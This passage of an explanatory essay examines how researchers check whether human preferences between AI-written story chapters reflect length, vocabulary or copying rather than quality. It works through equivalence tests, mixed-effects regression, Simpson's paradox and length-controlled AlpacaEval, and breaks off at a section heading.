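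Training made the 7B planner copy much more. The share of unseen trigrams in its traces fell from 60.7% to 29.8%, and precision against the character sheets rose from 0.244 to 0.322, although the traces were about as long as before. Little of this copying reached the chapters, whose share of unseen trigrams was nearly the same with the trained and untrained planners. Annotators saw only the chapters, so copying in the traces could not have influenced them directly.

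### What overlap can say about a preference

The shares of unseen trigrams are similar, so annotators probably didn't prefer RL-Trained to Base because one copied many more phrases than the other. But the systems may still have copied different kinds of text. One chapter might reuse a character's name and the name of his island, while another repeats half of an earlier conversation, and both could reuse the same number of trigrams. Reading the longest matching passages would distinguish these cases.

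RL-Trained had higher ROUGE-L precision, so annotators may have rewarded a closer fit with the story so far. Annotators do mention fit in their written explanations. One preferred a Base chapter to an RL-Trained one because the Base chapter fitted the established characters and plot better, and also praised its new elements. Copying alone isn't enough to win, since SFT copied the most and lost to every other system, but SFT's repetition could have hidden any benefit from copying.

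As with length and vocabulary, whether borrowing is a confound depends on the question asked. In their question on creativity, Huot and colleagues asked whether a story included original elements that the prompt hadn't mentioned. In their version, Gurung and Lapata left that out and asked about engaging characters, themes and imagery, and about avoiding clichés.

A phrase can be absent from the story information and still be a cliché. In one published trace, the trained 7B planner wrote seven times that the chapter "ends with a sense of" something, usually closure. If those words don't occur in the story information, the program counts them as unseen every time. A follow-up paper, *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2025), reported that planners trained with the original reward often repeated themselves and gave generic writing advice instead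 of specific plans. Its revised reward subtracts a plan's benefit for a random chapter from another book, so advice suited to any novel receives a lower reward.

The change roughly tripled the share of unique words in the final plans, from 0.046 to 0.136. A plan has only about 100 tokens, so a share of 0.046 would leave it with about five different words. Gurung and colleagues therefore presumably pooled the plans before counting. Pooling lowers the share when plans repeat each other's wording, which a separate count for each plan would miss.

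The same kind of subtraction could improve measures of copying. Researchers could calculate a chapter's ROUGE-L precision against its own story information, then subtract its precision against an equally long sample of another novel's story information. If the two scores were 0.29 and 0.25, common words would account for most of the first score, and only the remaining 0.04 would reflect the chapter's own story.

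Repetition requires separate measures. Huot and colleagues reported how often trigrams recurred within a story and across a system's stories for different prompts. Human writers scored 15.5 for repetition within a story and 19.2 across stories, while the model writing in one go scored 28.8 and 33.4. A high score across stories suggests that a system tells similar stories whatever the prompt. Gurung and Lapata's measures include neither kind of repetition, although repetition was the main fault of SFT's chapters.

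New phrasing also isn't necessarily good. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions in short passages of fiction by people and language models. The writers counted an expression as creative if it was novel, made sense on its own and fitted its context. The researchers also measured how unusual each expression's word sequences were in trillions of tokens of language-model training data, a much stricter test of novelty than absence from a prompt. The writers judged the most unusual quarter of expressions not creative about 91% of the time.

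That figure partly reflects how rare creative expressions were, since the writers judged only 7% of the expressions they rated to be novel. More unusual wording was more likely to be judged creative, with the odds roughly doubling for each standard deviation of novelty. But about a quarter of the creative expressions were less unusual than average, including "Even when you're here, you're not here", from a human-written story. GPT-5 wrote of a whisper that "embarrassed the chairs", which was highly unusual but, according to the annotation, didn't work in its context. A measure of unseen trigrams would still give that phrase full marks if its wording didn't appear in the story information.

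## Comparing the average length and vocabulary of two systems

The usual check on a preference study compares averages. Researchers measure every chapter, average the results for each system, and test whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain. In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, the paper on the next-chapter study, Gurung and Lapata give these averages for the four 7B systems:

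| System | Average words | Unique-word share | Unseen trigrams | ROUGE-L F1 | ROUGE-L precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1,486.5 | 32.7% | 77.8% | 0.10 | 0.286 |
| SFT | 1,278.1 | 23.7% | 53.8% | 0.09 | 0.308 |
| Base-Reasoning | 1,568.0 | 31.8% | 77.5% | 0.11 | 0.282 |
| RL-Trained | 1,479.5 | 33.2% | 77.2% | 0.11 | 0.306 |

They describe SFT's chapters as "significantly shorter and less lexically diverse" and report few statistical differences among the other systems. Their conclusion that annotators judged the content depends on two unsafe assumptions: that systems that don't differ significantly are equal, and that comparing equal systems would reveal any bias in the annotators.

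### The analysis of variance

Gurung and Lapata used a one-way analysis of variance, which tests several averages at once. It compares the differences between systems with the ordinary variation among each system's own chapters:

F = n × (variance of the systems' averages) / (average variance within a system)

Here n is the number of chapters per system. If the systems' true average chapter lengths were equal, F would usually be around 1, and a much larger value would be unlikely to arise by chance. The researchers ran one test for each measure, and only the test for ROUGE-L precision was significant. A significant F means that at least one average differs from the others, but it doesn't show which one.

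The paper doesn't make clear which systems these tests covered. It mentions the tests while discussing the systems other than SFT, which suggests that SFT was left out, but its explanation of the ROUGE-L result groups SFT with RL-Trained. It also doesn't report the F values, how much the chapters varied in length, or the number of chapters, which could be the 20 per system that annotators judged or all 181 in the test set.

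We can narrow this down with a rough calculation if we assume that the chapter lengths had a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 700 words. The real chapters in the study's 30 novels had a standard deviation of 58% of their average length. At the same proportion, Base's chapters would have a standard deviation of about 870 words, so by using 700 we assume that the models' chapters varied somewhat less.

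| Systems tested | Chapters per system | F for word count | F needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, Base-Reasoning, RL-Trained | 20 | 0.10 | 3.16 |
| Base, Base-Reasoning, RL-Trained | 181 | 0.89 | 3.01 |
| All four | 20 | 0.62 | 2.72 |
| All four | 181 | 5.62 | 2.62 |

Only the last test would have shown a significant difference in length, so the researchers probably didn't run it. With 20 chapters per system, SFT's chapters would not have been significantly shorter than Base's either. If the paper uses "significantly" in its statistical sense, the researchers most likely measured all 181 chapters and left SFT out of the analysis of variance.

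### No significant difference is not equality

Base-Reasoning's chapters were on average 81.5 words longer than Base's. With 20 chapters per system and a standard deviation of 700 words, a test would need a true difference of at least about 640 words, or 43% of Base's average, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the true difference was 149 words (10%), the test would fail to detect it about nine times in ten.

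A non-significant result may simply mean that the study was too small, as Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests*. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which deals with claims that a shrunken model performs as well as the original, includes a promise, made before the research began, that "we will not interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence".

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the systems differ by enough to matter, and requires evidence to reject it. The researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they consider too small to matter. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a true difference below the negative margin and the other to rule out one above the positive margin. If both succeed, they can treat the systems as equivalent for practical purposes. They can reach the same result by checking whether the 90% confidence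 interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error at its own end.

For Base-Reasoning and Base, with a margin of 149 words and 20 chapters each, the calculation is

standard error = 700 × √(2/20) ≈ 221 words

90% interval = 81.5 ± 1.69 × 221 ≈ −290 to +455 words

The data are consistent with Base-Reasoning writing anywhere from 290 fewer words than Base to 455 more. This interval includes zero, so it isn't evidence of a difference, but it also extends far beyond 149 words in both directions, so it isn't evidence of equivalence either. Lakens calls such a result undetermined.

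More chapters would help, and so would comparing the two systems chapter by chapter. Both systems wrote a chapter for the same point in the same novel, with length limits based on the real chapter, so a long real chapter would tend to produce two long generated ones. A paired test removes this shared variation. The paired rows below assume a correlation of 0.8 between the two systems' chapter lengths, which gives the differences in length a standard deviation of about 443 words.

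| Chapters per system | Test | 90% interval (words) | Entirely within ±149? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Unpaired | −290 to +455 | No |
| 20 | Paired | −90 to +253 | No |
| 181 | Unpaired | −40 to +203 | No |
| 181 | Paired | +27 to +136 | Yes |

Even the full test set is too small for the unpaired test. By Lakens's formula, the test would need about 380 chapters per system to have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence, even if the true difference is zero.

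In the last row, the systems are equivalent even though the difference is statistically significant, because the interval excludes both zero and 149. The same combination occurred in *NOLLI* (2026), which tested language models on puzzles in English and Korean with a margin of 10 percentage points. Four of the 12 models had a detectable difference in accuracy between the languages, but it was at most 4.8 points, so the researchers treated the two versions as equally hard.

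Vocabulary needs the same test. RL-Trained's share of unique words was 1.4 points higher than Base-Reasoning's. If the share typically varies by 6 points from chapter to chapter, the unpaired 90% interval is −1.8 to +4.6 points with 20 chapters and +0.4 to +2.4 points with 181. With a margin of 3.3 points, about a tenth of Base's share, only the larger sample would establish equivalence.

These results depend heavily on the margin, so researchers should set it before they see the data. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, which was about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation and less than the usual disagreement between annotators. It also reported results for margins of 5 and 7 points. When there is no better basis for choosing a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect the study could reliably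 detect. For 20 chapters per system, that would be roughly 650 words, a difference most annotators would notice. The 10% margin used here is only a round number. A better margin for a story study would be based on evidence of how large a gap has to be before it changes people's choices.

### The chapters annotators actually read

Equivalence tests concern what the systems would write in general, but annotators could respond only to the chapters they read. If the 81.5-word difference comes from the 20 judged chapters, it is the exact difference for those chapters and requires no statistical inference.

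Sassenhagen and Alday (2016), in *A common misapplication of statistical inference*, object to using significance tests to check whether two sets of words in a language experiment differ in length or frequency, because these tests concern all the words the researchers could have chosen, most of which no participant will see, and don't show whether a difference affected the results. Of 86 articles in one neurolinguistics journal that reported known properties of their materials or participants, 58 used such tests, and 47 of those treated a non-significant result as proof of a match.

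In Sassenhagen and Alday's simulations, relying on these tests could also lead researchers to wrongly reject half or more of their experiments as confounded, even when the effect under study was large. Sassenhagen and Alday recommend matching the materials as well as possible, reporting averages and spreads without significance tests, and including the possible confound in the analysis of the results.

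This makes it more important to know how many chapters the averages in the next-chapter study cover, a number that is missing. If they cover all 181 chapters, the gap among the 20 judged pairs could easily have been 90 words larger or smaller, under the same assumptions as before. The two systems' averages in the chapters annotators read might have been almost equal or about 170 words apart.

*Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* (Sathya, Huang and Cheng, 2026) reports a similar check on far fewer texts. The researchers had one model write 12 stories, three in each of four tones: surreal, clinical, melancholic and witty. Each of 115 readers rated one story. The stories averaged 408 words, and their length didn't differ significantly between tones, so the researchers concluded that the ratings reflected style rather than length.

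With three stories per tone, that test had little chance of detecting a difference in length. The shortest story had 366 words and the longest 470 (slightly over the 450-word limit), which suggests a standard deviation of about 32 words. The average lengths for two tones would then have to differ by about 73 words, or 18% of an average story, for the difference to be significant. Reporting the four average lengths would have been more informative than the test. The study's design offers better protection against length bias, because readers never saw two stories side by side and so couldn't pick the longer one.

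### Equal averages and biased annotators

Suppose two systems, A and B, write equally long chapters on average. In ten of twenty pairs, A's chapter is 300 words longer, and in the other ten, B's is. Annotators who always pick the longer chapter would choose each system ten times. The researchers would find equal average lengths and a tied result, even though the annotators based every choice on length. The same could happen with vocabulary.

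Equal averages can help show whether length gave one system an advantage over the other, which is what matters for RL-Trained's lead over Base. They can't show that annotators were unbiased. A length bias that favours each system equally often would make a real lead look smaller. If system A's content would win 80% of comparisons, but annotators choose by length alone in half of them, A's win rate falls to 65%.

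The narrower claim holds if the effect of length is roughly linear, meaning that every extra word changes the chance of winning by the same amount. Then

advantage from length = effect per word × average difference in words

If 100 extra words added 5 percentage points, Base-Reasoning would gain about 4 points against Base from its 81.5 extra words. RL-Trained's chapters were 7 words shorter than Base's on average, so it would lose about a third of a point. Variation in length within pairs would not change these estimates, because the longer and shorter cases cancel out.

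The effects of length differences don't cancel across pairs if annotators respond to which chapter is longer, not by how much. Suppose A's chapter is 100 words longer in 15 of 20 pairs and 300 words shorter in the other five. The two systems' average lengths are equal, because 15 × 100 = 5 × 300, but annotators who always choose the longer chapter would prefer A by 15 to 5. This worry is realistic because the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* responded much more to which text was longer than to the size of the gap.

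Researchers can guard against this by also reporting how often each system's story was the longer one. *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides the word counts needed to do this for 12 *New Yorker* stories and three models' versions of each plot. Li and colleagues say that stories from the same plot tend to have similar word counts, which reduces the possible effect of length. The table compares the Claude model's stories with the others.

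| Compared with | Average words | Claude's average (1,322.5) is lower by | Plots where Claude's story was shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,696.5 | 22% | 11 of 12, with one tie |
| GPT-4 | 1,590.7 | 17% | 11 of 12 |
| *New Yorker* originals | 1,645.1 | 20% | 12 of 12 |

Claude's stories were almost always the shortest, so a reader who favoured longer stories would rank Claude last for nearly every plot. The average lengths of the originals and GPT-4's stories differed by only 3%, and the original was longer for seven plots and shorter for five. The largest gap for a single plot, though, was 301 words.

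### Which results length could explain

For the next-chapter study, the averages can at least be compared with the results. The table shows the winning system's averages minus the losing system's for each 7B comparison.

| Winner and loser | Overall preference | Difference in words | Difference in unique-word share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Trained over Base-Reasoning | 11–6 | −88.5 | +1.4 |
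| RL-Trained over Base | 13–4 | −7.0 | +0.5 |
| Base-Reasoning over Base | 12–6 | +81.5 | −0.9 |
| RL-Trained over SFT | 18–2 | +201.4 | +9.5 |
| Base-Reasoning over SFT | 15–3 | +289.9 | +8.1 |
| Base over SFT | 17–3 | +208.4 | +9.0 |

The first row is the best evidence for Gurung and Lapata's view. RL-Trained's chapters were on average 88.5 words shorter than Base-Reasoning's, but annotators preferred them. The same was true of the 3B models, where RL-Trained's chapters were 88 words shorter and RL-Trained won by 10 to 6.

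A linear length effect also can't explain the first and third rows together. To account for all of Base-Reasoning's lead over Base, 100 extra words would have to add about 20 percentage points to the win rate. RL-Trained would then have won only about 32% of its decided comparisons with Base-Reasoning, but it won 65%.

The 11 to 6 lead could be due to chance, since 17 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about a third of the time. RL-Trained's lower average length also doesn't mean that its chapter was shorter in most pairs. It could have been 50 words longer in 12 of the 20 pairs and about 296 words shorter in the other eight, and the average would still be 88.5 words lower.

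The same argument can't be made for vocabulary, because RL-Trained had a higher unique-word share than both untrained systems. More than half of its 1.4-point lead over Base-Reasoning would be expected from its shorter chapters alone, and the rest is small. But a small difference in the same direction as the preference is weaker evidence against a vocabulary explanation than a difference in the opposite direction. The only opposite difference was in Base-Reasoning's win over Base, where the preferred system had the lower unique-word share.

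The three comparisons with SFT give the most decisive results but are the least useful for detecting bias. Annotators would reject SFT's repetitive chapters whether they judged by story quality, length or range of vocabulary, so SFT's heavy defeats can't support one explanation over the others.

At most, the results are evidence against the hypothesis that annotators considered only length. If chapter lengths varied as assumed above, SFT's chapter would have been longer in about 18 of its 60 comparisons, and annotators who considered only length would have preferred it in those, but it won eight. Length could still have influenced many of the choices, alongside the repetition. A more useful test would take only the pairs in which SFT's chapter was longer, because there a preference for length and a dislike of repetition predict opposite choices.

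## Testing for length and vocabulary effects within each pair

Annotators choose between two particular stories, so the direct test for a length effect relates each choice to the difference in length between those two stories, rather than to the systems' average lengths. If people choose system A's story more often when it is the longer one, length and preference are correlated, and the strength of that correlation can be used to estimate how often A would win if the two stories were equally long.

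### The regression

The standard tool is logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a two-way outcome from other measurements. It works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds are 0 when A has a 50% chance, positive when A is the favourite and negative when B is. For choices between A and B, the model is

log-odds of choosing A = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> × L + β<sub>2</sub> × V

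L is the number of words in A's story minus the number in B's, and V is the same difference in lexical diversity. The slopes β<sub>1</sub> and β<sub>2</sub> measure how much the choice shifts with each difference. If β<sub>1</sub> is 0.2 per 100 words, an extra 100 words in A's story would raise A's chance of being chosen from 50% to 55%. The intercept β<sub>0</sub> is A's advantage when the two stories are equally long and equally varied. MATTR or MTLD is better for V than the share of unique words because it is less correlated with L.

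A simple invented case uses only length, and only which story was longer. Annotators judge 200 pairs, with L set to +1 when A's story is longer and −1 when it is shorter:

| | Pairs | A chosen | Win rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's story longer | 150 | 105 | 70% | ln(105/45) = 0.847 |
| A's story shorter | 50 | 20 | 40% | ln(20/30) = −0.405 |
| All | 200 | 125 | 62.5% | |

The intercept is 0.221, halfway between the two log-odds. This converts to a win rate of 1 / (1 + e<sup>−0.221</sup>), or about 55.5%. A's raw win rate was higher because A had the longer story in three quarters of the pairs.

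The adjusted figure is also less certain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 69% for the raw rate, but from about 47% to 63% for the rate at equal length. Because the adjusted interval includes 50%, A's remaining lead could be due to chance. The adjusted interval is wider because the estimate gives the 50 pairs where A's story was shorter as much weight as the other 150.

With real word counts, researchers have to decide how to model the effect of length. The basic model assumes that every extra 100 words shifts the log-odds by the same amount. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* responded mainly to which text was longer, so it makes sense to also fit a model that records only which story is longer, and see whether the intercept changes. The estimate also needs some pairs of similar length, or a mix of pairs where A's story is longer and pairs where B's is. If A's story is always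 at least 50 words longer, the regression has to extrapolate to equal length, and the data can't show whether the linear trend holds there.

### Repeated judgments

The confidence intervals above treat the 200 choices as independent, which is reasonable if 200 people each judged a different pair. But many studies ask the same people about many pairs, and several people about each pair. Suppose seven annotators read the same two stories, and all seven choose the longer one because it happens to have a better ending. The regression treats their choices as seven independent pieces of evidence for a length preference, although they all come from one pair. Similarly, if one annotator loves long stories and judges half the pairs, that person's taste can create a length effect for the whole study.

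A mixed model deals with this by adding a term for each pair and a term for each annotator:

log-odds of choosing A = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> × L + β<sub>2</sub> × V + u<sub>pair</sub> + v<sub>annotator</sub>

The term u represents anything else about a pair that makes all annotators lean towards A's story, and v represents one annotator's general leaning towards A. The model estimates how much these terms vary and includes that variation in the uncertainty of its estimates, which makes it wider. Researchers can also give each annotator a separate length slope, since people may differ in how much they enjoy long stories.

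The model should include terms for both pairs and annotators, because allowing for only one can make a result look far too certain. In the psychological-depth study, seven annotators each judged 20 pairs of stories by GPT-5, with its reasoning length set automatically, and its predecessor GPT-4o. They chose GPT-5's story in 84 of 140 judgments, or 60%. If the judgments were independent, the 95% interval would be about 52% to 68%, entirely above 50%. Resampling the pairs 10,000 times, which allows for differences between pairs but not between annotators, put GPT-5 ahead 99.9% of the time. But a mixed model with terms for both gave an interval of 43.4% to 77.5%, which includes a tie.

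The difference comes from the seven annotators. Across the whole study, one chose the story by the newer type of model in 80% of pairs and another in 36.7%. Seven other readers might have had the opposite preference overall, and collecting more votes from the same seven can't rule that out.

### Where the method comes from

Researchers developed this kind of adjustment for chatbot rankings. AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. In the original version, a model could raise its score by writing longer answers. The baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

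*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* fitted a logistic regression with terms for the model, the length difference and the difficulty of each instruction. It then set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rates. In the regression, the effect of length levels off as the difference grows, so a gap of one standard deviation has about three quarters of the maximum effect and a gap of two has nearly all of it. After the correction, the baseline model's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots, from 0.94 to 0.98.

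The correction didn't remove all sensitivity to length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's corrected win rate still ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length the researchers requested. Some of that variation may be legitimate, because a model asked for a different length also writes different content.

*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, August 2024) applied the idea to human votes. Controlling for length and markdown, the codes for headings, lists and bold type, changed the ranking of chatbots. A later version added the number of emojis and the emotional tone of the answer. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) warns that the analysis is still observational, and that a positive tone may be linked to better answers. In fiction, length may likewise be linked to better stories.

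### The psychological-depth study

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* offers the most detailed pair-level check on stories. The researchers wanted to know whether reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, write stories with more psychological depth. They took 20 premises, 15 from r/WritingPrompts and five from the writing site Reedsy. For each premise they made three pairs:

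- GPT-5 with its ordinary reasoning against GPT-4o
- GPT-5 with about 1.5 times as much reasoning against GPT-4o
- DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, against DeepSeek-V3, which shares the same underlying model

Each story had a target length of 500 words. The researchers chose seven students of English or psychology from 70 applicants to be annotators, and paid them $100 each. The annotators didn't know which model had written which story, and typically spent about five minutes on a pair. For each pair, they chose the story that was more authentic, provoked more emotion, inspired more empathy, was more engaging and had the more complex narrative, and then the one they preferred overall. Each annotator judged 60 pairs, for a total of 420 overall choices.

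The reasoning model won 55.2% of the comparisons overall. GPT-5 won 60.0% with ordinary reasoning and 62.9% with extra reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1 won 42.9%. None of these three separate results was statistically significant in the mixed model, which accounted for variation between pairs and between annotators. The annotators agreed with one another barely more often than they would have by chance.

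For the surface measures, the researchers used a simpler method than the full regression. For each pair, they subtracted the other story's measurement from that of the reasoning model's story. They then correlated this difference with the share of the seven annotators who preferred the reasoning model's story. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together in a straight line, and −1 means that one falls in a straight line as the other rises. Because each pair contributes only one data point, this method doesn't count seven votes on one pair as seven separate tests of length. Every annotator judged every pair, so an annotator's general preference for reasoning models affects all the shares equally.

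The confidence intervals in the table are calculated from the published correlations and the number of pairs. They do not account for three pairs sharing each premise.

| Difference between the stories | Correlation with preference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average sentence length | −0.59 | −0.73 to −0.40 |
| Number of sentences | +0.45 | +0.22 to +0.63 |
| Word count | −0.34 | −0.55 to −0.09 |
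| MTLD | −0.25 | −0.47 to 0.00 |
| MATTR | −0.04 | −0.29 to +0.22 |

### Why the length effect reversed

The correlation of −0.34 for word count seems to show that annotators preferred shorter stories. Within each family of models, however, the correlation was positive:

| Pairs | Number of pairs | Reasoning model's average extra words | Reasoning model's win rate | Correlation between extra words and preference | 95% confidence interval |
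|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 against GPT-4o | 40 | −41 | 61.4% | +0.19 | −0.13 to +0.47 |
| DeepSeek-R1 against V3 | 20 | +95 | 42.9% | +0.24 | −0.23 to +0.62 |
| All | 60 | +5 | 55.2% | −0.34 | −0.55 to −0.09 |

GPT-5 usually wrote the shorter story and usually won, while DeepSeek-R1 always wrote the longer story and usually lost. When the researchers pooled the pairs, those with many extra words were mostly DeepSeek pairs, and those with fewer words than the rival were mostly GPT pairs. This difference between families made the overall correlation between length and win rate negative, even though longer stories did slightly better within each family. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

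The families differ in much more than length, so the contrast between them provides only two data points, which many things could explain. The correlations within families are better evidence about length because they compare pairs from the same models. Combining these two correlations gives about +0.21, with an interval from −0.06 to +0.44. Annotators may have ignored length or moderately favoured longer stories, but a strong preference for shorter ones is unlikely. Giving each matchup its own intercept in a regression achieves the same separation, because the length slope then depends only on differences between pairs of the same type.

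Across all 60 pairs, the reasoning models' stories averaged 536 words and the other models' stories 532, so comparing only these averages would not have shown that the length difference ran in opposite directions in the two families.

A general preference for longer stories can't explain which models won, because the winner's stories were shorter on average in both families. It is harder to say how the DeepSeek models would compare at equal length, because any estimate would have to extrapolate beyond the data.

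### Vocabulary and sentence length

Neither measure of lexical diversity correlated significantly with preference, though MTLD came close (p ≈ 0.054). The MTLD results are compatible with anything from no link to a fairly strong preference for the less varied story, and the MATTR results with a modest preference in either direction.

Seven votes also measure a pair's appeal only roughly, which weakens every correlation. The study estimates that about 3% of the variation in individual votes came from differences between pairs. For an average of seven votes, the share is

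7 × 0.03 / (1 + 6 × 0.03) ≈ 0.18

The other 82% is disagreement that seven votes are too few to average out. Even a measurement that perfectly matched the pairs' underlying appeal should therefore correlate with the votes at only about 0.42, the square root of 0.18. A vocabulary difference that correlated with underlying appeal at 0.5 would correlate with the votes at about 0.21, which a study of 60 pairs would usually fail to detect.

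In both families, the model whose stories won had the lower average MTLD (132 for V3 against 167 for R1, and about 120 for GPT-5 against 144 for GPT-4o) and the lower average MATTR. This lowers the pooled correlations, as happened with word count, so the annotators may have liked varied vocabulary within each family. The study reports only the pooled correlations for these two measures.

Preferences correlated most strongly with average sentence length, which Gurung and Lapata's check on the next-chapter study didn't include. GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's, and the shorter they were relative to GPT-4o's, the more annotators tended to prefer GPT-5 (a correlation of −0.55). Among the DeepSeek pairs the correlation was −0.25 and not significant, but the two models' sentences were almost equally long on average, so these pairs are a weaker test of the link.

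The correlation of −0.59 probably overstates the strength of the link, since its size exceeds the expected maximum of 0.42. That maximum is an uncertain estimate, and chance can push a correlation above it. The link is still unlikely to be due to chance alone, even allowing for the several features the researchers tested. The researchers suggest that GPT-5's lead may partly reflect a change in style.

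It is unclear what that change involves. Short sentences may be easier to read, or they may come with more dialogue, which annotators could like for other reasons. Estimating GPT-5's win rate at equal sentence length wouldn't settle this, because GPT-5 had the shorter sentences in nearly every pair. Other studies that match stories on word count and vocabulary can also leave an obvious difference in style unmeasured.

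The researchers also had a group of language models score each story. This judge gave the reasoning model's story the higher average score in 59 of 60 pairs. Its scores were related to more surface features than the human choices were. Within pairs, stories with fewer words, shorter sentences and lower lexical diversity tended to score higher for authenticity and engagement. The judge's usual bias towards length seems to be absent here, but this may again reflect the difference between model families, because the judge favoured GPT-5, which wrote shorter stories, by a wider margin than it favoured DeepSeek-R1.

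### Subtracting the effect of length from a score

When people rate stories instead of choosing between them, researchers can adjust the ratings directly. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 427 stories planned, written and revised in stages by people, GPT-4 Turbo or a mixture of the two. Four readers rated each story's creativity from one to seven. Longer stories tended to get higher ratings (rank correlation 0.178), so the researchers removed the part of each rating that word count predicted.

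To adjust ratings for length, researchers fit a line that predicts a story's rating from its word count, then subtract the prediction from the actual rating. If the line predicts 4.9 for a 200-word story and readers gave it 5.2, the adjusted score is +0.3. The method is easy to explain, and the adjusted scores can be used in any later comparison.

However, subtracting the line may remove part of a real difference between the systems. Suppose system A's stories average 200 words and a rating of 4, and B's average 300 words and a rating of 5. Suppose also that within each system, longer stories are rated no higher than shorter ones. A line through all the stories will still slope upwards, because B's stories are both longer and better. If lengths within each system have a standard deviation of 50 words, the line rises by 0.5 points per 100 words, and subtracting it reduces B's lead from 1 point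 to 0.5.

A regression that includes both system and length avoids this, because it estimates the slope from stories by the same system. In this example it would find a slope of zero and leave B's lead intact. The distortion was probably limited in Li and colleagues' study, where the link with length was weak, but it can be serious when the systems' stories differ greatly in length.

### Comparing within length bands

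Another option is to sort the stories into bands by length and compare systems within each band. In *Spoiler Alert*, Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used both this method and a regression, with an automatic measure of narrative tension as the outcome. A language model reads a story up to a certain sentence and predicts the ending 100 times. The score is the share of wrong predictions, averaged over many points in the story.

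*New Yorker* stories scored 0.765 on average and stories by leading language models 0.630, but the *New Yorker* stories were about two and a half times as long. A longer story might score higher simply because more can happen in it. When the researchers included word count in a regression, the gap shrank from 0.135 to 0.101. The bands gave a more varied picture:

| Words | *New Yorker* score (stories) | AI score (stories) | Gap |
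|---|---|---|---|
| 94–1,070 | 0.587 (6) | 0.636 (151) | −0.049 |
| 1,070–1,789 | 0.706 (26) | 0.633 (107) | +0.073 |
| 1,789–3,125 | 0.759 (69) | 0.618 (57) | +0.141 |
| 3,125–4,977 | 0.784 (160) | 0.534 (5) | +0.250 |

Comparing stories within bands doesn't assume that length has a linear effect. Here the gap seems to grow with length, which a single slope for all stories can't represent. But the first row has only six *New Yorker* stories and the last has only five AI stories, so the middle rows are more reliable. The *New Yorker* stories scored higher in both. Lengths can still differ within a band, by 1,800 words in the last row.

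For pairwise choices, the bands would group pairs by their difference in length, such as those where A's story is 50 to 150 words longer. The simplest version averages A's win rates in two bands, one where A's story is longer and one where it is shorter. In the earlier example this gives (70 + 40) / 2, or 55%, almost the same as the regression. When *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* tested this version, it reduced the influence of length but did less well than the regression, partly because one band is almost empty when a model nearly always writes more.

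Hu and colleagues instead match answers by length before the judging. Their version of AlpacaEval keeps baseline answers of different lengths and compares each new answer with one from the same length band. A story study could do the same if the rival system had written several versions for each prompt, but the researchers would have to choose which version annotators see.

### When adjustment removes real quality

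All these methods estimate what readers would prefer if length played no part. This is appropriate if length is a confound, but if it is a mediator, the adjustment removes some of the quality the study was meant to measure.

In the example with 200 pairs, A won 62.5% of the time, or 55.5% after adjustment. We can't tell from the regression which figure better measures A's storytelling, because that depends on what A's extra words add. If annotators choose A's stories for fuller scenes, such as the lighthouse keeper's quarrel, 62.5% is the fair measure, since the adjustment removes credit for scenes that take more words. If the extra words are padding, 55.5% is closer to the truth.

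Hu and colleagues argue that length helps mainly because longer answers contain more information. If so, setting the length difference to zero also removes much of the advantage of being more informative. In fiction, the equivalent of more information might be a fuller scene or a better-prepared ending.

Adjustment can also hide a system's failures. If A's stories are short whenever they lack ideas, the short ones will lose because they are poor, but the regression will attribute those losses to length and predict that A would have done better with more words. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* demonstrates this with altered GPT-4 answers. The researchers cut most of the answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The win rate was 3.7% without any length correction, but a simple correction raised it to 25.9% because the regression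 attributed the losses to length. The researchers then added a mild penalty on large length effects, so that the regression would attribute poor results to the model first. This reduced the win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

Something similar could happen in the next-chapter study, where the automatic cuts may have made SFT's most repetitive chapters some of its shortest. In a regression, annotators' dislike of repetition could then show up as a dislike of short chapters and make SFT look better than it was.

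The other three systems offer a cleaner test. One regression could cover all their comparisons by giving each system a strength, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and adding slopes for length and vocabulary. But without SFT, only 52 of the judgments on the 7B systems express a preference. The equivalence tests assumed that length differences within pairs have a standard deviation of about 443 words. Under that assumption, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a length effect, an extra 443 words would have to raise a system's chance of winning an otherwise even comparison from 50% to about 70%. Including SFT would increase the 52 judgments to 110 and lower the required 70% to about 66%, but it would also bring back the problem of the cut chapters.

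## What a preference means when the surface measures match

In the next-chapter study, RL-Trained and Base nearly matched on average length, unique-word share, unseen trigrams and ROUGE-L F1, but annotators preferred RL-Trained by 13 to 4. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* attributes the preferences to "higher quality storytelling". The preferences could also be due to chance, an unmeasured difference in style, or a difference in vocabulary that the measures were too coarse to detect.

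### Chance

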